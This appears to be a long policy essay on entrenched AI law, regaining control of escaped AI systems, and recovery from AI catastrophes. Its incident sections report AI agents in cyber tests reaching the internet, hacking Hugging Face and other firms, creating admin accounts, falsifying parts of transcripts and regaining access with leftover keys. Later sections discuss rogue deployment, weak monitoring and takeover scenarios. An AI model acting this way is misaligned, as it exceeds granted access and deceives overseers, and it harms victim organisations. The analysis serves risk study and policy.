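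Rozenshtein's distinction seems right for weights on their own, since no one reads them to learn what their author thinks. But protecting a model's outputs as speech could indirectly protect its weights too. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper, although neither is speech. A judge could apply the same reasoning to weights, because a chatbot needs them to answer.

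If the Supreme Court held that weights are protected speech, Congress could not overrule it with an ordinary law. Opponents would have to amend the Constitution or wait for the Court to change its mind. That can take much longer than rewriting a statute the Court has misread. In January 2009, Congress rewrote the law on unequal pay 20 months after a ruling had made it harder to sue. The Court ruled against the federal income tax in 1895, and the amendment that reversed the ruling took until 1913.

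| Decision | Who can undo it in the ordinary way | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president or a successor | The December 2025 order on state AI laws |
| Agency rule | The agency | The diffusion rule |
| State law | The state's legislature and governor | The Colorado AI Act |
| EU regulation | The Parliament and member states, on a proposal from the Commission | The EU AI Act |
| Federal statute | Congress and the president | Section 230 |
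| Supreme Court ruling on the Constitution | The Court itself, or two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states | A possible ruling that weights are speech |

Such a ruling would not end all regulation. Under the strictest test for limits on speech, a law survives if it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. A law against posting a model online might pass if the model could help someone make a pathogen. But the government would have to defend each law in court, often with evidence about a disaster that has not happened yet. Similar arguments could weaken laws that help people notice harm. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test of whether states may force AI companies to disclose information.

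Even a temporary court decision could have permanent effects. Suppose a judge suspends a licensing law in March, a developer publishes its weights in April, and a higher court restores the law in September. The government has won the case, but the weights are already on other people's computers. If the judge had instead wrongly upheld the law and the higher court had struck it down in September, the developer could have published then, five months late. That delay would still be a harm, particularly if the weights are speech, so it makes sense to follow Vagle's recommendation that legislators build First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required prompt decisions, quick access to a judge, and a burden of proof on the censor. A licensing law with those protections would be more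 likely to survive, and would do less harm to developers if the regulator was wrong.

### Sunset clauses, reviews and adjustable thresholds

Legislators can try to avoid entrenchment by giving a law an expiry date, known as a sunset clause. Supporters then have to win another vote to keep the law. This sometimes works, as when several American surveillance powers lapsed in March 2020 because politicians could not agree on how to renew them.

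But a temporary law can gather supporters before it expires. Levinson and Sachs cite President George W. Bush's tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, which were due to end in 2010. By then, letting them expire would have felt like a tax rise to the people who benefited. Congress extended them, then made most of them permanent in 2013.

The closest precedent for the three-year freeze in Obernolte and Trahan's draft is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from introducing new taxes on internet access for three years. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. The permanent ban may have been good policy, since cheap internet access has many benefits. But the precedent suggests that states should not count on recovering their powers over AI after three years, especially if the companies that gained from the freeze are richer by then.

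A sunset clause is dangerous in a law that restricts the release of weights. If Congress let such a law lapse in December and renewed it in February, a developer could publish a model in January, and renewal would not bring the weights back. A two-month gap would matter much less in a rule about how long companies keep records. Legislators who want an expiry date could keep the old restrictions in force until they vote on renewal.

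Scheduled reviews avoid this gap because the law stays in force while officials examine it. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It can add a high-risk use itself, and one factor it considers is how easily people could reverse the harm. A review is worth much less if nobody has to respond to its report, but legislators can require a vote on its recommendations within a fixed time.

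Some laws also let regulators update their technical thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, and the Commission can change that number without a new Act. California's law on frontier models, the most advanced ones, uses 10^26, but a state department can only make annual recommendations to the legislature for a new definition.

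The power to adjust the computing threshold matters because training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year, then in three years developers could match a model that is exactly at the threshold today with an eighth of the computing. The new model would be just as dangerous but would escape the law. The Commission could respond by lowering the threshold, but it could also raise it to please companies. Legislators who delegate this decision should require the regulator to publish its reasons and should keep the power to block a change.

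A law with an adjustable threshold can still become entrenched in other ways. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) discusses a theory in which the agencies built around a landmark law help entrench it. An agency that administers a law for ten years acquires staff, procedures and allies. By then, it may be easy to change the threshold but hard to question the decision to regulate by counting computing operations.

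### When durable rules are worth having

People sometimes want a rule to be hard to change. Levinson and Sachs give the example of independent central banks, which governments create partly so that politicians can't cause inflation to win an election. A government that can bind itself to repay its debts can also borrow more cheaply. Stable rules also let people settle an argument and move on to other issues.

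Companies need some of this stability to invest in safety. A laboratory for testing dangerous capabilities might cost $30 million and take six years to pay for itself. A company has little reason to build one for a testing law that the next legislature is likely to repeal in two years. Durable rules also protect safeguards from lobbying. If a repealed safeguard is hard to restore, a company that opposes it has to defeat it only once. A repeal that lets developers publish model weights could do permanent damage, because published weights can't be recalled even if the law is later restored.

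The legal scholar Richard Lazarus faced a similar problem in designing climate laws, which impose costs now for benefits that come decades later. He rejected an unrepealable statute as constitutionally doubtful and too extreme, and preferred measures that would give the law its own defenders. Tradable emissions permits are one example, because their owners would lose money if Congress abolished the scheme. Mandatory outside audits, one of the subjects of the FRONTIER Act, could give AI laws similar defenders by creating a profession that benefits from keeping the audits. Auditors might also defend useless paperwork, so a law that depends on them needs regular evidence that their audits find real faults.

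It makes sense to protect the purpose of such a law more firmly than its details. A legislature could require by statute that a model be tested before its weights are released, and let a regulator revise the list of tests every year. It could also require a year's notice before any repeal of that requirement takes effect. A later legislature would have the same powers and could cancel the notice period, but its members would have to do so openly and take the blame if something went wrong.

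## Whether control over a runaway AI system could be regained

A law can require a company to switch off a dangerous model, but the company can obey only if it still controls every running copy. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. No known system has reached that point. In 2026, though, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies took between nine days and seven months to discover the break-ins.

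### From a forbidden action to a system nobody can remove

The mildest failure is an unauthorised action, in which the system does something nobody permitted while still running on machines its developer controls. The main uncertainty is whether anyone will notice in time. Once someone does, they can end the run within minutes, although they may be unable to undo what the system has already done.

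An AI system is harder to withdraw when a copy runs on machines its developer can't reach. The developer can't switch that copy off, but the owner of the machines can, if told which ones to check. Problems are also harder to notice, because the developer has no record of what the copy does. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it as an agent deliberately creates such a copy.

The worst case is a system that can resist removal, for example by replacing deleted copies faster than people find them. Nobody can then withdraw the system, or they can do so only with ruinous losses. Repair is of little use while the system can attack a restored hospital network again the next day. People also lose later choices, because every plan has to allow for how the system might respond. At worst, people might not survive.

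### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible to solve in the intended way. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, which evaluates advanced AI, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate what went wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the exercises were automatically marked.

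According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. This happened over a weekend. Early on Sunday 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them, though Wijk and colleagues could not identify it. Hugging Face shut out the rest on Monday.

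Hugging Face announced the break-in on Thursday 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alert about activity inside OpenAI's systems led to an investigation, which connected OpenAI's agents to the attack a day later.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a run of the same hacking exercises, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic knocked out the software store they were using to communicate. After finding that agents had gained administrator access, OpenAI replaced the store and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had a new message board. Despite several alarms,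 the incident managers did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

The clean-up took longer than the attack. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They also began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July they believed they had shut down everything running on the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found one more version and shut it down. Deleting copies would not have been enough, because on 19 July agents running on a different model had already found access keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access at OpenAI.

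Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes similar repairs. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, some programs the agents had installed could return after someone deleted individual copies. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets that the public downloads. If the agents had altered those files, people might have downloaded them before anyone noticed. But the agents copied private data and four private collections of code, and no repair can make those secret again.

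### Four more break-ins at Anthropic

On 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began a review of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that within a day staff had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left a contractor's test environment connected. The two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins before it notified them.

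Claude Mythos 5 caused the widest spread by publishing a malicious program on PyPI, a public library of software. The program ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the site's security software removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems.

The review had missed some test runs. In August, while collecting records for METR, staff found a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That model had tried eight times to quit its exercise, but the quit command did not work. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It could do this only because it had kept records of the runs, and it would have had no such records for a copy running on someone else's machines.

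| Incident | Time until the developer knew | Spread | What stopped it | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 9 days | About 700 agents, several groups of machines | Many agents ended for an unknown reason, and Hugging Face shut out the rest | Loss of private data and code |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | About 7 months | One known victim | The model used up its token budget | Changed settings, exposure of one person's information |
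| Claude Opus 4.7 | Up to 3 months | One company, in four runs | The company's system stopped responding | Loss of user data, one deleted account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Up to 3 months | 15 systems | PyPI removed the program | Theft and use of a company's credentials |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Up to 3 months | One company's application | The model stopped once it recognised that the target was real | Unauthorised access |

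The developer did not notice and stop the break-in in any of these cases. All five involved unauthorised actions by models that were still running under their developers' control, even when programs the models had written were running elsewhere. Anyone who knew what was happening could easily have stopped them. In a further case, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model again took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

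### What removing an escaped system would take

If a system escaped, people would have to find its copies, cut off the machines and money it depended on, and repair the damage.

Finding most of the copies may not be enough. If a system has 20 copies and investigators have a 95% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all 20 is only about 36%. OpenAI overlooked a version of its model on its own machines for six days, even though it had every right to search them.

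Investigators also need records they can trust. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. Three people could not read all the material, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

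Defenders don't have to find every copy at once if they can delete copies faster than the system makes new ones. Suppose a system has 100 copies, each copy makes one more every week, and defenders then delete 40% of the total. The number of copies grows by a fifth each week. If defenders delete 60% instead, the number shrinks by a fifth each week and falls below one after about 21 weeks. If suitable machines are so scarce that only one copy in four can make another each week, deleting 60% halves the number every week, and it falls below one after about seven weeks.

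Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, show how long the last copies can survive. Conficker appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited, and infected millions of computers. Companies and researchers worked together to block the internet addresses through which its makers could send it instructions, and it never did the damage people had feared. But in 2019 it was still on an estimated 500,000 computers.

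Large AI models would have much more difficulty spreading this way. Conficker took up less than a megabyte and ran unnoticed on ordinary office computers. A model the size of Kimi K3 is more than a million times as large and needs expensive specialised equipment. Most such equipment is in data centres, whose owners can see how much electricity it uses and expect payment for its use. Banks and cloud companies can therefore help by freezing accounts. During its break-in, even Mythos 5 could not pay for a phone number after trying several methods, though it eventually found a way to continue without one.

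This advantage will shrink as smaller models improve. An agent built on an open-weight model might not need to move its weights, because many companies already run the same model. A capable AI system could also change its behaviour in response to the people hunting it, whereas a worm only follows the program its maker wrote.

After removing the system, people would still have to repair the machines it had used. OpenAI and Hugging Face both rebuilt machines instead of only deleting what the agents had left. This is sensible because it is hard to prove that an intruder has left nothing behind. Companies with skilled engineers and good backups can rebuild their machines in days or weeks. A water utility that must wait months for replacement parts may have to choose between running equipment it can't trust and cutting off its customers.

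### Three last resorts

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined what a government could do if these ordinary measures failed and an AI system that had spread around the world threatened immediate catastrophe. Vermeer chose three responses that one country could, in principle, carry out quickly by itself. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), he found that none was reliable and all could do enormous damage.

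One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to produce an electromagnetic pulse that would damage electronics over a wide area. *How to kill a rogue AI*, a Vox article about Vermeer's work, describes Starfish Prime, a 1962 American test that put out streetlights in Hawaii, hundreds of miles away. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres could also bring down the power grids that hospitals and water supplies depend on. Another nuclear power might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. If the AI survived on protected machines or in countries outside the pulse's range, people would have to fight it without electricity.

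Shutting down the global internet would separate the AI's copies from one another and from most of their targets. But the internet has no single off switch, and one government probably could not cut all its cables and alternative routes. Even a partial shutdown would interrupt payments, deliveries, emergency calls and the communications that defenders needed. The copies would keep running on the machines they had already reached, so people would have to find them before reconnecting.

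The remaining option is to release specialised "tool AI" that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. This might do the least harm if it worked. But it would put a second self-spreading program into the same networks, where it could damage other people's systems or itself escape control. Defenders would also have to build it in advance, without knowing what the rogue system would be like.

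Before taking any of these steps, a government would need to be very sure what it was facing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants playing senior American officials responded to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They identified attributing the attack correctly as a key need in shaping the international response. In July, it took four days from the public announcement to connect the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI, even though both companies were willing to share what they knew. Rival governments might take much longer, and if one blamed the other for an attack by a rogue AI, the mistake could start a war.

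Cooperation between data-centre owners is a much better option, but they have to arrange it before an emergency. They could agree whom to call, what evidence would justify switching off a customer's machines, and who would compensate the customer if the suspicion proved wrong. A wrongly suspected customer might lose a few days' work, which is far easier to repair than damage to a national power grid.

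### How close present systems are

Experts disagree about whether AI systems are close to being able to resist removal. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, although they were improving at relevant skills such as working without supervision. In May METR published a study of the risk that AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the study, agents in February and March could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very robust. Daily AI Bites' *METR Study* reports that METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

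The attack on Hugging Face two months later gives some support to each side. Hundreds of agents divided up the work, and Wijk and colleagues think that together they achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. But the agents did little to resist when Hugging Face shut them out. One mistook the loss of access for an overloaded service and decided to wait until it recovered.

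In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. This is her personal view, but the worry is reasonable because these agents drew attention to themselves by causing an outage, and more capable ones might not. Anthropic considers its own incidents serious but narrow. Each involved a single model that kept to its assigned task, did not work with other agents and did not try to hide what it had done. In simulations based partly on the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Even 30% is far too high for a system with internet access.

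Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting in ways their developer did not intend, from very low to low. METR reviewed the report in October, and its best guess was that the rating was right as of July. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of their safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

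METR and Anthropic roughly agree about how large the risk was in July, but METR's explanation is less reassuring about the future. A developer can keep good safeguards when it builds a more capable model, but the protection from a model's limited abilities disappears as those abilities grow. Anthropic's rating therefore needs fresh evidence for each major new model, preferably before the company lets that model act on its own.

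Developers could also test how well they could regain control. One team could start 20 harmless copies of a model in unexpected places on the company's own machines, and another team could try to find them and shut them down. If the second team found only 18 after a week, the company would know it could not count on finding every copy of an escaped system.

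## Which AI catastrophes humanity could recover from

If people could not regain control of an AI system, or stop someone from misusing one, a great many people might die. The survivors' prospects would depend partly on how many of them there were, but even more on whether the cause of the disaster was still active and working against them.

### Deaths and recovery are separate measures

A global catastrophe does serious harm to people across the world. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a catastrophe endurable if humanity could eventually recover from it or cope with it. His examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years. An existential catastrophe either wipes out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently destroys most of its potential. An endurable catastrophe can still be unacceptable,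 since the ten-year empire could permanently destroy a persecuted people.

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes permanent: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse in which people survive but never rebuild civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation continues but stays stuck in a terrible form. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, also counts a world in which progress stops far below what is possible, for example because a stable global regime blocks new technology. That case is more debatable because the people living in such a world might be content with it.

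Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the first step, from peace to 99% dead, is the greater loss. Parfit thought the last 1% mattered far more, because the survivors could have descendants for another billion years. If Earth could support a billion people throughout that time, each living about a century, there would be 10^16 future lives, more than a million for each person alive today.

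Many people don't think possible future lives count as much as present ones, but they still have reason to measure deaths and recovery separately. A war might kill seven billion people and leave enough survivors to rebuild within a few centuries. A small group might seize permanent control of every country and kill only a few thousand. The war would kill far more people, but it is the only one of the two from which humanity could recover.

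It may be impossible to tell whether a catastrophe is existential when it happens. Suppose a collapse leaves a million survivors with a 60% chance of ever rebuilding. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves) discusses whether a definition should depend on what eventually happens or on the chances beforehand. If the definition depends on what eventually happens, nobody will know for centuries whether this collapse was existential. Governments need a definition based on chances, because they have to act before anyone knows the outcome.

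### Evidence on recovery from collapse

People have recovered from terrible disasters. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, and the population took about two centuries to return to its earlier level. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 killed around 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90% of the buildings. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez, a researcher who has studied such recoveries, says that trains were running again by the second day and that a bank reopened within days, although she believes the bomb had killed all its staff.

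In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, she considered much larger disasters, which kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people. Even the last would leave 800,000 survivors, and she thinks they would probably avoid extinction. They could live on stored supplies while they learned to farm and fish, and between one and two billion people already grow their own food. If half the world died, the food in shops and grain stores would last the survivors a few weeks at most, but if 99% died, it could last for years.

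Rodriguez's main argument is that survivors would be scattered. Suppose eight million people are left in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99% chance for each, the chance of extinction rises to 45%, but she doubts that groups that large would be so likely to die out. She expects extinction to become more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

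These are rough estimates. Rodriguez spent five to ten hours on how people would manage without modern food, water and power, and relied on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews with experts. She also describes explorers who did not know how to find food and starved in places where local people lived well.

Population could recover faster than technology. At 2.2% a year, the fastest growth in history, a population increases tenfold in little more than a century. Rodriguez guesses that rebuilding modern technology would take a couple of thousand years at most. *How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) estimates about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. That allows about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to develop a complex pre-industrial society and 500 to industrialise.

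The estimates differ largely because Jehn starts with hunter-gatherers, while Rodriguez assumes that survivors would know what was possible and have old machines to take apart. Jehn is also unsure whether survivors would industrialise at all. Arguably only Britain has industrialised without another country to copy, and people have already burned much of the easily reached coal. But the ruins would contain plenty of refined metal.

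Haydn Belfield, in *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023), also considers a permanent collapse unlikely but possible. He thinks the political and ethical systems that would dominate the rebuilt world matter more. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* adds that recovering technology would not guarantee a good future, because people would have to survive dangerous inventions again. If survivors have a 90% chance of rebuilding and then an 80% chance of surviving that second dangerous period, their chance of doing both is 72%.

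The historical record is too limited to show how likely recovery would be. No known collapse has killed more than about a fifth of the world's population, so there is no example of humanity recovering from a loss of 90%. Hiroshima could get help from the rest of Japan, but no outside help would be available after a global collapse. Archaeological evidence that Jehn describes also suggests that populations with frequent setbacks recovered faster, and modern societies have had little practice at recovering. The record is also biased, because if humanity had ever failed to recover, nobody would be here to study it.

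### AI catastrophes compared

Bostrom observes that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why people would not rebuild. This is difficult for most natural disasters, such as earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, because they end and survivors can rebuild. In some AI catastrophes, though, an AI system or the people who control it would remain and prevent recovery.

**An engineered pandemic** could kill more people than any natural one, especially if an AI system helped the attacker choose and make the pathogen. But a pathogen can't deliberately seek out survivors, and it has trouble reaching people who are few and far apart. Remote islands might keep it out entirely. The disease would also leave roads, libraries and power stations standing, which is why Rodriguez considers extinction exceedingly unlikely after a pandemic that kills half the world's people. The greater danger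 is that the attackers survive with the same model and laboratory, and release another pathogen once people start to travel again.

**A failure of infrastructure** might begin with a fault in AI systems that manage electricity, water and payments. At first it would kill relatively few people, and nearly everyone able to repair the damage would still be alive. Deaths would rise as water pumps and food deliveries stopped. Manufacturers build the largest electrical transformers to order, and replacing many at once could take years. Faults that struck every continent on the same day would be much worse than the same number of local faults, because no working region would be left to send spare parts. The survivors would still probably recover if they could run the repaired systems without the faulty AI.

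**An accidental war** could start with a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. AI might help an officer recognise such a mistake, or it might speed up decisions until nobody had time to question the alarm. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. That toll falls between Rodriguez's 50% and 90% cases, so by her reasoning humanity would probably survive.

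In **a failed takeover**, an AI system tries to seize control and people defeat it. The fighting might do as much damage as a pandemic or a war, but people could rebuild if they had removed the system. If they suspected that copies remained, they might have to do without computer networks until they could build machines they trusted. That would slow the recovery, but survivors who could farm and keep order without networks would have time to rebuild.

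**A successful takeover** is different because the system could act against any attempt to recover. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a fictional example in which the victims' efforts to recover make the system stronger. According to *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, an AI system obtains computing power through fraud and theft, then releases a disease that only it can partly cure. Institutions desperate for a treatment give it more computing power, which it uses to build robots that replace human workers.

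Scattering would no longer protect the survivors, because the same system could find one group after another. Rodriguez's figure of 1 in 3,000 depends on the groups failing independently. If there is a 30% chance that the system finds and kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 30%, however many groups there are. The system might instead keep people alive but never let them govern themselves, which would be an unrecoverable dystopia.

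**A permanent seizure of power by a few people** could have the same result without any AI system disobeying its owners. Dictatorships have often ended because the ruler died or the army changed sides. Spain held free elections within two years of Francisco Franco's death in 1975. In December 1989 Romania's army stopped defending Nicolae Ceaușescu, and he lost power the same day. Armed machines that obeyed only the ruler would not change sides, and the ruler could leave them instructions to follow after his death. Foreign armies have also overthrown dictators, but no foreign army would exist if one group controlled the whole world.

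Calling such a regime "permanent" is still a strong claim, because the rulers might quarrel or their machines might break down in ways they could not repair. Nobody has ever tried to run such a regime, so it is hard to say whether it would last 50 years or 5,000. The table covers only sudden catastrophes, although people might also lose control slowly.

| Catastrophe | What could remain active | Could people recover? | What could prevent recovery |
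|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | The pathogen, and perhaps the attackers | Probably | Repeated attacks |
| Failure of infrastructure | The fault, until engineers fix it | Very probably | Dependence on the faulty systems |
| War begun through error | Cold weather and hostile governments | Probably, but perhaps over centuries | Further wars, or too few survivors |
| Failed takeover | Hidden copies of the system | Probably, if people can remove it | A second attempt |
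| Successful takeover | The AI system | Probably not | The system's resistance |
| Permanent seizure of power | The rulers and their machines | Only if the regime fails | Loyal machines and no outside opponents |

### Whether there is only one try

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for existential risks because nobody can learn from the error. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this argument to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. *Resources for Chapter 10*, on their book's website, defines the challenge as reliably getting useful work from such a system without causing a catastrophe.

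They argue that developers can safely experiment on an AI system only while it is too weak to take over. At some point, a system may become strong enough to do so. It will then have options that no earlier system had, so its past good behaviour may not continue. If its goals differ from its developers' goals, it may have behaved well because it was waiting for such an opportunity. A method that worked on a hundred weaker systems could therefore fail on this one, and nobody would be able to correct the mistake.

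*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares this problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can send a probe new software, but they can't reach it to repair it if the equipment that receives the software fails. In November 1982, NASA sent its Viking 1 lander on Mars an update to improve battery charging. The update accidentally overwrote data the lander needed to point its antenna at Earth, and NASA never regained contact. Similarly, a developer's plan to correct an AI system after launch fails if the fault makes the system resist correction.

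A critic can accept all this and still expect earlier trial and error to help. A comment on the same essay quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who objects that Yudkowsky often conflates having to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn much from earlier experiments and failures. Yudkowsky and Soares must also show that those lessons will not carry over well enough to that try.

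The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there will be a single critical moment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what an AI system can do from the power it has. Power also requires money, equipment, access and other people's cooperation, and organisations usually grant these slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. On this view, an AI system would have to prove itself on less important tasks before anyone let it run a power grid, and people would learn what to fix from its failures on those tasks.

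Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm. For example, hospitals can keep offline backups, and companies can limit what any one account can do. These defences also help against criminals and careless employees, so they are useful even if forecasts about superintelligence are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that restricting AI to a few companies could make those companies single points of failure. With many developers and defenders, one mistake would be less likely to cause failures everywhere at once.

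The two sides disagree most about speed. People can learn from many generations of AI before one could take over if new abilities take decades to turn into power, but they may learn almost nothing if a system can improve itself and gather resources within weeks. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay that argues for the pessimistic view, thinks three years of work with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about three times less likely. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that AI's uneven abilities have weakened the old assumption that everything would seem fine until it was too late.

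They also disagree about whether defences would work against a much more capable opponent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people with good tools to keep up, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find attacks that no human has imagined. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports each side in part. The agents obtained access that nobody had granted them, which counts against the idea that people will hand over power gradually. But Hugging Face could shut them out with ordinary security measures.

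An invented example shows how much the risk of an AI takeover depends on learning from failed attempts. Suppose AI systems make up to ten attempts, and the first has a 5% chance of success. If the chance stays the same each time, the overall probability of a takeover is about 40%. If people learn enough from each failure to halve the chance of the next attempt succeeding, the overall probability is about 10%. But if AI improves faster than the defences and the chance doubles each time, a takeover is more than 90% likely by the fifth attempt.

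In all three versions, one success ends the series. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people cannot learn from that success, but this does not show that people will be unprepared for it. Resilience is worth building whichever side is right about speed, but it is not a good reason to run an experiment whose failure could be final, because people cannot know beforehand that their defences are strong enough.

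### Whether a smaller disaster would serve as a warning

Some people hope that a recoverable AI disaster will come first and prompt governments to act. People who work on AI policy call such an event a warning shot. Disasters sometimes lead to reform. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans because its maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous liquid. The following year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Congress could build on a bill that reformers had introduced in 1933.

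Yudkowsky and Soares think warning shots might come, but say people must prepare now to use them. *Will there be warning shots?*, on their book's website, gives the example of the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to find the cause and change the design. Plane crash investigators also work from detailed records and tests. AI developers often can't explain an unexpected action this way, so they may stop one kind of bad behaviour without finding its cause.

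People may not agree that they have had a warning. The pseudonymous writer Gwern made this point about Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in 2023. He argues that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw from an event, and that others can dismiss the same event as a minor bug. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, investigators might never find the conversation in which it did so. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether Covid-19, which killed millions of people, came from a laboratory.

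*Warning shots for AI existential risk* examines possible disasters involving pandemics, military AI and cyberattacks on infrastructure. It concludes that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response. For example, a government might punish the country it blames for a cyberattack but leave the rules for AI developers unchanged.

A disaster can also leave people less able to deal with the next one. A discussion of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* includes Yudkowsky's complaint that about half of the United States reacted to Covid-19 by refusing vaccines. He exaggerates, but the share of American children starting school who were vaccinated against measles fell from about 95% before the pandemic to below 93% five years later. After an AI disaster, a frightened government might also give more authority to military AI, or give its leader emergency powers that nobody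 could later take back. According to a comment on *Irrecoverable collapse*, even a society that rebuilt might be more likely to become totalitarian or give its AI worse values.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of an existential catastrophe is 10%, and a smaller disaster happens first. There is a 50% chance that it prompts reforms that cut the risk to 5%, a 30% chance that nothing changes, and a 20% chance that the damage and panic raise the risk to 20%. On average, the risk falls to 9.5%, an improvement of only half a percentage point to weigh against the deaths in the disaster. A modest chance of a bad reaction can cancel most of the benefit of a likely good one.

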